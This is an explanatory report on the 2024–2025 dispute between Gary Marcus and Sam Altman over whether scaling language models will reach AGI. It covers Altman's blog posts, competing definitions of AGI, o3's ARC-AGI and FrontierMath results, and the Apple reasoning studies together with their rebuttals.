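# Gary Marcus's dispute with Sam Altman over AGI and superintelligence, 2024–2025

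## What did Altman claim about AGI, and why did Marcus object?

In the first half of 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that superintelligence was close. AGI means AI with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the field's methods for years, rejected both claims. The two men disagreed about whether companies could reach AGI by continuing to scale up the method behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They also had very different standards for what would count as AGI.

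### The two men

Altman came to AI from investing. He succeeded Paul Graham as head of Y Combinator, and he told the podcast Conversations with Tyler that its business was to start companies that would not otherwise happen. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was running it when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The board dismissed him a year later and reinstated him within days. He had not always sounded optimistic about advanced AI. In a 2015 essay, according to Time, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

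Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University. His dissertation was about the mistakes children make when learning the past tense ("goed" for "went"), and he disputed the view that a neural network without rules could explain them. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016.

Marcus's best-known attack on the field is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Marcus granted that it works well when rough answers are enough, but argued that it fails on cases unlike its training data. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, a story about a thirsty person with a cold who has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks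 the mixture and dies. Marcus thought more data would not fix such errors, and he proposed hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. He was more cautious in the text than in the title, writing that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

Altman responded in April 2022 with a joke that contained no argument: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Marcus was still quoting it three years later.

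### The technology in dispute

ChatGPT runs on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scaling means improving such a model by adding training data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction improves along a smooth curve as these inputs grow, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Companies took this pattern as a reason to spend on scaling. Marcus objected in 2022 that the curve describes the prediction of words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that it is an observed trend that could stop, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had begun to do.

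By the end of 2024 OpenAI had begun to scale test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer questions rather than to train. Its reasoning models, o1 and the newly announced o3, are LLMs with further training, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they use more test-time compute the longer they work on a question. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) accepted that this would help for a while on some kinds of problem. He noticed that developers kept demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they can generate verified training data in bulk, and he doubted that it would carry over to the open-ended real world. Research tools built this way still produced hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

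Altman counted test-time compute among the resources that a company scales, so he saw reasoning models as continuing the old trend. But Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that if developers needed a new technique, adding data and compute to plain LLMs had not been enough. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the success of a reasoning model could not by itself settle the disagreement.

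### Altman's three posts

*Reflections*, which Altman (2025) posted on 5 January, California time, is mostly about OpenAI's history and his own dismissal. The contested sentences come near the end. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to turn its aim to superintelligence. His only dated forecast was that in 2025 "we may see" the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. He also hoped that superintelligent tools "could" massively accelerate science and increase abundance.

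The post has no date for AGI, but Altman told Bloomberg around the same time that it would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Readers soon confused knowing how to build AGI with having built it. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told his followers on X on 20 January that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that they should cut their expectations "100x".

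Outsiders could not easily check Altman's claim to know how to build AGI, because he described no method and offered no measurements. Marcus replied that month with a list of problems he considered unsolved. Other researchers were also cautious. Time cited a survey of more than 2,700 of them, who collectively estimated a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027. That estimate does not contradict a forecast for January 2029, but it shows little confidence.

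*Three Observations*, of 9 February, comes closest to a technical argument. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", mainly training compute, data and test-time compute. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. For example, if one model costs $100 million and a model one step better costs $1 billion, the next two steps of the same size would bring the cost to $10 billion and then $100 billion.

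Taken alone, that would be a reason to stop spending, but Altman used two other observations to argue that companies should continue. The second was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he cited the price of OpenAI's own models, which had dropped about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. The third was that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", so returns would grow faster than even exponentially rising costs. The case for ever larger investment depends on this third claim, but he gave no data for it.

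Altman did say the impact would be significant only "if these three observations continue to hold true", which comes close to Marcus's point that scaling laws are trends and not laws of nature. Their main disagreement is over the word "intelligence". Kaplan's curves measured how well models predict text, and Altman applied them to intelligence without justifying that step.

Ten days later Marcus cited Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as evidence that the trend had ended. By Musk's account it had 15 times the compute of its predecessor, yet its output to Marcus confidently described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. Under Altman's formula, however, 15 times the compute is only about 1.2 tenfold increases, so a modest improvement is roughly what one should expect. A disappointing model is therefore weak evidence against Altman, and his rule is very hard to refute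 until someone defines a scale for measuring intelligence.

Altman's February post has few dates. He wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers regarded this claim as marketing. Altman imagined a software agent that would "eventually" do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He wrote that in a decade, "perhaps", everyone would be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today, and that "we can now imagine" a cure for all diseases.

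By June, Altman's tone was bolder. He opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) explained takeoff as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. By choosing the word "gentle", Altman placed himself among those who expect takeoff to be at least fairly slow. The singularity is an older idea, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise in 2005. According to Fortune (2026), Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

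Altman claimed that humanity was close to building superintelligence, that 2025 had brought agents able to do "real cognitive work", and that AI tools were already speeding up AI research. He called this speedup "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. He also said scientists had told him they were two or three times more productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages should then have doubled or tripled too, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Hanson's question does not refute the productivity claim, because wages can lag behind output by years, but Altman's evidence for it was only anecdotal.

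Altman forecast that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. His guess was that by 2035 "maybe" people would go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next.

Altman hedged his forecasts for particular years, but he said without hedging that takeoff had started, and he named no test for that claim. Marcus had most reason to dispute Altman's claims that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 would take the field very far. Marcus had written in February that reliable AI would probably need "genuinely new ideas".

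### Four definitions of AGI

Altman's January phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" refers to the charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018. A month later he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered a looser wording. Time described the reported terms of an undisclosed agreement that defined AGI financially. Under that agreement, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. Marcus quoted his own definition in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*. He dated it there to May 2023, but also to around the time he offered Musk a bet on AGI, which was in 2022.

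| Whose definition | What counts as AGI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Whether physical work counts |
| Altman, February 2025 | A system able to "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields" | How many fields, and with how much human help |
| Microsoft agreement, as Time reported it | A system able to generate the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, then $100 billion | What the system can do |
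| Marcus, 2022 | Intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's | How reliable is reliable enough |

Altman's imagined AI software engineer shows how much these definitions differ. He wrote that it would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. Similar agents working in many fields would arguably satisfy his February wording. They would fall short of the charter's definition because they are not highly autonomous, and further short of Marcus's because a worker with unpredictable gaps is not reliable. Someone who knew in January 2025 how to make these agents could therefore say "we know how to build AGI" and be right by Altman's February wording but wrong by the other two definitions. Under the financial definition, the same sentence is a business forecast, and a bold one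 for a company that lost billions a year and did not expect a profit before 2029.

Marcus set a high bar because, he argued, general intelligence requires the ability to cope with new things, and a system that "beats most (untrained) humans most of the time" may still lack it. The weakness of his definition is that people are unreliable too, and he named no error rate at which a machine would pass, so a determined sceptic could always find another mistake. Marcus partly addressed this problem by attaching concrete tasks to the bet he offered Musk, such as watching a film and explaining accurately what is going on in it.

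### The quarrel of June 2025

Within hours of the June essay, Marcus wrote on X, "Sam keeps doubling down on bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep," then asked, "Did Elizabeth Holmes do the same?" The post included a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Holmes. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about its technology. Joe Wilkins reported the exchange for the news site Futurism in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*.

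Altman replied that he respected Marcus's "commitment to the bit", and added, "Can't tell if he is a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest." He said OpenAI had hundreds of millions of happy users and the fifth biggest website in the world, and that people reported the biggest change ever to their productivity. "We deliver," he wrote, "he keeps ordering us off his lawn." Marcus answered that he would be praising OpenAI if not for the hype, much of it encouraged by Altman, which had "massively overstated what the technology can do today and in the near future" and which he thought was harming the world.

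In his first post, Marcus argued that the promises were growing faster than the means of keeping them, which anyone can test against the forecasts. His Holmes comparison is an insult, since it implies fraud and he offered no evidence of fraud with it. Altman's "troll" and "intellectually dishonest" are also insults. Altman's list of successes shows that people find ChatGPT useful, which Marcus did not deny, but it doesn't show whether superintelligence is near. At most, Altman's record of delivering products makes his predictions about the next one somewhat more credible.

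Mowshowitz criticized the same essay, but unlike Marcus, who thought Altman was promising too much, he took the promises seriously and thought Altman had passed too lightly over what would follow if they came true. Altman had written that people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz replied that nobody adapts to being killed, or to competing with something sufficiently more capable. Altman also expected people to "merge" gradually with machines. Mowshowitz replied that in chess, teams of humans and computers beat computers alone only briefly, after which the humans added nothing.

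Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism concerned Altman's two-step plan for safety. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. Altman did not explain how to do the first. Mowshowitz also thought the two steps conflict, because users cannot have wide freedom to direct their own AI if every AI must serve what humanity collectively wants, and someone has to decide what that is. He was more forgiving about Altman's failure to name the new social policies that a richer world might consider. He reasoned that such a world does not exist yet, and that anyone who spells out its trade-offs early invites attack from every side.

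## What did o3's ARC-AGI score show about general intelligence?

On 20 December 2024, sixteen days before Altman posted *Reflections*, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored far above any earlier language model on ARC-AGI, a test of novel puzzles. Marcus and the test's creator, the computer scientist François Chollet, both disagreed with admirers who thought AGI had arrived or was very close. However, Chollet thought o3 had overcome a basic weakness of language models, while Marcus did not. Results over the following months supported Marcus's view, but later results have mostly supported Chollet's.

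### How the puzzles work

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, described one that o3 failed. The grid contains coloured rectangles and single blue squares, and the solution is to draw a line between the blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue. A person would compare the grids in one pair, notice which rectangles changed colour, guess that the line crosses exactly those rectangles, and check this against the other pairs.

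Chollet made 1,000 of these puzzles by hand. Because each puzzle has a different rule, a solver can't get far by recalling old answers. The only knowledge it needs is a basic grasp of concepts such as objects, symmetry and spatial relationships, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and kept 100 private for contests without internet access. The other 100 are called "semi-private" because the organisers use them to test commercial models, whose owners could in principle see the questions.

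Ordinary language models did badly on ARC-AGI. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet's report on the o3 test, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). But the test's design did not block every shortcut. Chollet wrote that brute-force enumeration could have reached up to 50% years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could now score 81% on the private set. Those entries were specialised for ARC puzzles, so a high score alone could not prove general intelligence.

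### The score and its price

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, ran o3 on the semi-private set at two compute levels. The model scored 75.7% within the $10,000 cost limit for the public leaderboard, and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. As Mitchell understood the procedure, o3 tried each puzzle six times at the lower compute level and 1,024 times at the higher one, then gave its most frequent answer.

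A 172-fold increase is a little over two tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase added about five percentage points. This is consistent with Altman's logarithmic rule, although two measurements can't establish a curve. Mitchell also thought 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions. For a score of 75.7% on that many puzzles, sampling error alone is about eight points either way.

ARC Prize has changed its estimate of the cost twice. Willison recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the 400 public evaluation puzzles in the cheaper mode, or about $17 each. Multiplying by 172 gives about $2,900 a puzzle in the expensive mode. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so in March 2025 ARC Prize used the prices for o1-pro, a much more expensive model. One row of its table still seems to use that estimate. It lists $66,772 for the same 400 puzzles, ten times the original, which implies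 about $29,000 a puzzle in the expensive mode. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Its estimates for the semi-private set are now $26 a puzzle in the cheaper mode and $4,560 in the expensive one.

The amount of computing stayed the same across these estimates. Only the assumed price changed, from about $60 per million tokens to about $600 and then to $80. All three are hypothetical retail prices for a version of o3 that OpenAI never sold, and not what OpenAI spent to run the test.

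### Marcus's objections

The next day Marcus, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, called the best results "truly impressive" but was not persuaded. He objected that OpenAI had presented a curated demonstration of a product the public could not try, and that outsiders had not tested it, except, arguably, Chollet and his partner on one task. The demonstration kept to mathematics, programming and puzzles, which suit synthetic data (training examples generated by a program or model). The model was also "insanely expensive", he wrote, and passing ARC-AGI might be necessary for AGI but was not sufficient.

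Marcus was right about the expense. He cited an estimate that o3's most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as paying online workers. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle and now lists that version at $4,560 a puzzle, or about 900 times as much, although the cheaper mode cost only about five times as much as a person. But expense stopped being a valid objection to the method within a year, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved a comparable score for about $12 a puzzle, roughly 390 times less, largely because it made far fewer parallel attempts.

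His point about synthetic data is harder to judge. Developers did use such data on ARC puzzles, despite Chollet's design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, describes heavy use of it by NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, with 24.03%. But nobody outside OpenAI knew how much o3 relied on synthetic data. Mitchell thought it probably didn't, but said she wasn't certain. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, which would have been the most direct way to find out how much that training helped.

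Marcus's weakest argument was that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it were robust across most problems. Companies choose names for many reasons, so the name is little evidence of what o3 could do.

Chollet agreed completely with Marcus that the test was not sufficient for AGI. He wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet," because it still failed on some very easy tasks. He said AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. Marcus quoted Chollet's caveats and complained that o3's fans had ignored them, but he did not quote Chollet's equally emphatic praise.

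### Had o3 learned to reason about new things?

Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs. A prompt retrieves one, and the model applies it. This can make the model very good at familiar tasks, but a new task may require a program that isn't in the store, and ordinary language models could not assemble one from the programs they had. Chollet guessed that o3 could. He thought it searched through many possible written chains of reasoning, probably using a second model to rate how promising they were, until it had in effect composed a new program in plain English.

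If so, o3 had fixed what Chollet called "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". Marcus disagreed. He saw nothing in the presentation to suggest that OpenAI had solved the problem of handling cases unlike the training data, which he had been writing about for 26 years. But Chollet's explanation supports Marcus on scaling. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," Chollet wrote, adding that further progress would depend on new ideas.

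Chollet admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked. Mitchell reported that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought o3 might be a single language model writing out its reasoning, with no separate search. Chollet also saw two weaknesses in the method he described. First, a model has to judge each chain of English sentences, because a computer can't run it and check the result as it can with a program, and the model may judge badly on unfamiliar problems. Second, o3 depended on examples of reasoning written by people.

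Mitchell found the performance "quite amazing" but asked whether o3 had solved the puzzles by the kind of abstraction they were meant to measure. She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need little training, few examples and modest computation, and o3 clearly did not meet the last condition. She compared o3 with a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout extremely well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed, which suggests that it had learned patterns of pixels rather than the concept of a paddle. Mitchell wanted o3 tested on variations of the same puzzles, and on the same concepts in other settings. Her doubts overlap with Marcus's, but she was more specific about which experiments would resolve them.

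### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was a different model from the December 2024 version. OpenAI had tuned it for chat, enabled it to read images, and given it less test-time compute, and had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned too few answers for a reliable score.

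In March, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules and demand deeper abstraction. The released o3 scored 1.9% and 2.9% on it. Chollet had forecast in December that o3 might score under 30% on this benchmark even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released model's scores are far below 30%, but they don't quite test his forecast, which concerned the December model running with much more compute.

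These numbers support Marcus's warning about demonstrations. A prediction of the product's ARC-AGI-1 score based on the December result would have been more than 20 points too high. The gap does not show that the December score was false, since ARC Prize ran that test itself. The released model's 53% was still about ten times GPT-4o's score.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, gave a similar result. OpenAI announced in December that o3 had solved about 25% of them. When Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, ran it on the released model in April, the model solved about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more compute or a stronger setup, and that the two results came from different versions of the problem set.

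There was also a dispute about FrontierMath's independence. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but a private promise is a poor substitute for outside testing, so Marcus's complaint was fair here as well.

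### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026

The conclusion that o3 had mastered one format and little else was reasonable in the spring of 2025, but it did not last. The scores in the last column below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | o3, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 | Best commercial models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the compute | 53% | 98.5% (several models) |
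| ARC-AGI-2 | Chollet's forecast: under 30% | 2.9% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet launched | Not yet launched | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) with the standard set-up; 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) with its maker's memory features |

Small systems improved on ARC-AGI-2 too. ARC Prize reported that the winning contest entry in 2025 scored 24% and cost 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal reported that four teams passed 85% on the private set a year later, and that the winner scored 91.25%.

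ARC-AGI-3 replaces the old format with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Models were still failing in May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one configuration and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

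The two configurations differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI's own adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software with the higher score. The software clearly mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that similar memory features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to only 38.3% on the public games. People also remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with humans fairer. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the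 games with the standard harness, and no model has yet done that.

o3's better score had cost about 170 times as much as its lower one, but Astra's better score cost less than its lower one. Astra's full run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, which produced the better score, and about $26,000 with the standard harness. Within the standard harness, the highest reasoning setting was both the most accurate and the least expensive.

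These results count against the strongest version of Marcus's doubts, that such models succeed only on predictable problems that developers can prepare for. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. OpenAI could study the public games, so targeted preparation may explain part of the improvement, but ARC Prize scored Astra on different games.

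Marcus can also find some support here for neurosymbolic AI. Astra kept track of the games in a compact algebraic shorthand. In a separate trial with a code sandbox, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners, the kind of executable programs that Chollet had found missing in o3. But Marcus had wanted engineers to supply the symbols and rules, and Astra made up its notation as it went.

His other doubt, about open-ended problems, remains. ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world, so it does not call Astra AGI. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and Faisal says its tasks require a solver to create new ideas. Most people would find that hard too. If the organisers now need such tasks to defeat AI, they may be running short of puzzles that are easy for regular humans, which Chollet gave as a sign that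 AGI is near.

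## Do language models have the reasoning limits Marcus described?

Language models in early 2025 had most of the faults that Marcus listed in his answer to *Reflections*. At least two persisted into 2026. Models still hallucinate and still make errors in long calculations when they can't run code. But Marcus also argued that these faults keep language models from reaching AGI. That claim has lost much of its support because OpenAI's models have since solved open problems in mathematics.

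### The list of January 2025

Marcus posted his list the day after Altman's essay. He wrote that the problems were well known, some of them for decades, and that nobody had a "principled" solution to any. He seems to have meant a method that removes a whole class of errors, not just the examples people have complained about. He did not say he was certain that AGI was far off, and he promised to look at new evidence.

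Marcus cared most about distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is trained on and those it is used on. He called it "the whole ballgame" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from examples that all end in 0. A person who had seen the same examples would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network may answer 1110, because a final 0 was always right in training.

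Marcus's explanation of hallucination dates from 2001. In a database, each person has a separate record with fields such as place of birth, and a query returns either the contents of a field or nothing. A neural network instead stores what it has learned about everyone in the same set of numerical weights, so when it lacks a fact about one person, it can still produce an answer that would suit similar people.

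Marcus said less about the other problems. He called common sense "still dodgy", warned that some of o1's benchmark results might be fragile or hard to replicate, and noted that leading figures in the field had acknowledged possible diminishing returns from scaling pure LLMs.

### Small changes to familiar problems

Marcus's main evidence for distribution shift was an Apple study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It took 100 questions from a popular set of school arithmetic problems and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. A model that understands the method should do about equally well on every version. The researchers also wrote harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions containing an irrelevant remark.

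| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

One question included an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This is arguably a failure of common sense more than of arithmetic, since the size of the kiwis doesn't affect how many there are.

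In *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, Marcus concluded that nobody could build reliable agents on a foundation where changing a word or two can change the answer. The table's last column, for irrelevant remarks, supports him, but the column for new names and numbers supports him much less, at least for the strongest models. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point with new names and numbers, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops they measured would not be statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer. Even with irrelevant remarks, o1-preview lost about 19 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o, so the problem was already getting smaller.

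Marcus also cited a study in which o1's score on competition problems fell 30% after minor changes, such as new variable names. The study, *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), altered 100 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. It changed only the variable names and wording in 63 of them, and also changed the numbers in the other 37. For example, one problem's grid of points was extended from 2011 to 4680, which changed the answer from 10,053 to 23,398.

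Marcus put the drop at 30%, but the paper's figures differ from his and from each other. The abstract gives o1-preview's drop as 19.6 points, or 46.8% of its score, while the results section gives 17%. The other models' scores also fell, so there is little doubt that the effect is real.

The meaning of the effect is less clear. When Gulati and colleagues trained a model further to imitate contamination, its score on the original problems rose from 23% to 80%, but its score on the altered ones rose only from 12% to 33%. So memorising published answers can produce a large gap by inflating a model's score on the original problems. That is a good reason to distrust benchmark scores, as Marcus did, but it does not show that the model can't do the mathematics at all, and o1-preview solved some of the altered problems.

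### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple's second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), drew much more attention than the first. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

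The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to near zero at around eight. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 or 50. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Their results did not improve even when the researchers supplied the complete algorithm, so that a model only had to carry out the steps.

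In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that language models could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had solved by computer in 1957. He thought the chances of such models reaching AGI were "truly remote". He acknowledged that many people also fail the puzzle with eight disks, but argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability.

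The best-known rebuttal was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that models were cutting their answers short because a full list of moves was too long, and quoted output from one that gave this reason. He also noticed that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible instances of another puzzle, River Crossing. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs of people cannot cross in a boat that holds three. He then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he admitted running too few trials for firm statistics.

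Marcus answered in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the eight-disk solution's 255 moves are well within the output limits. Lawsen's own figures support him, since the solution needs roughly 2,550 tokens at about ten a move, and the models had up to 64,000. Marcus later dismissed the rebuttal because it had begun as a joke. That was a poor reason to ignore it, since its point about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs from their analysis.

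Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then independently reran both puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it did far better than Apple's results suggested, and reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. Another retest, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), also found that output limits were not the main cause of failure on Hanoi. The retests therefore support Marcus on Hanoi, but Apple's River Crossing results had exaggerated the models' weakness.

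Even so, a sudden collapse does not prove that a model lacks the method. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of making 255 correct moves in a row is about 8%. At 99.9%, the chance is about 77%. Shojaee and colleagues objected that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its output, but a model without randomness can also make occasional mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) treats such mistakes as an engineering problem and describes a system built around language models to eliminate them over very long runs of Hanoi, where 20 disks take more than a million moves.

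Marcus replied that Lawsen's programs were "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic and the models needed it. Later evidence fits this fairly well. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two leading models still collapsed on long circuit problems without tools, and that letting them run code largely prevented this. But the models write this code themselves, as GPT-6 Astra did when it built its own maze solvers for ARC-AGI-3. If a language model can supply the symbolic part on its own, the Hanoi result shows a limit on what it can do without tools, but is much weaker evidence about a product that can run code.

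### Was Marcus testing the right models?

Many others shared Marcus's doubt that scaling would be enough. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% thought that scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science said the question was about LLMs, but the question covered current AI approaches in general. The Decoder reported that 60% expected human-like thinking to require methods that are at least half symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position.

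The survey shows that Marcus's view was mainstream. It is weaker evidence that the view is correct, because it records expectations, and 67% of respondents worked in academia, where few people see the leading companies' unreleased models.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, criticized Marcus's tests in early 2025. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and income, and found that it left out some states. Todd pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 without the newer reasoning training. When Todd gave the same request to o1, which cost $20 a month, it listed all 50 states. He added that Marcus had previously cited failures that newer models overcame. GPT-3 could answer most of the questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2 in 2020, and GPT-4 could answer most of a later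 list of 15 that GPT-3 had got wrong.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus had already answered a similar charge from the journalist Casey Newton by distinguishing between improving on a specific example and fixing a general class of errors. Once he publishes a question, it can enter the training data, so a later correct answer is weak evidence that the general problem has been fixed.

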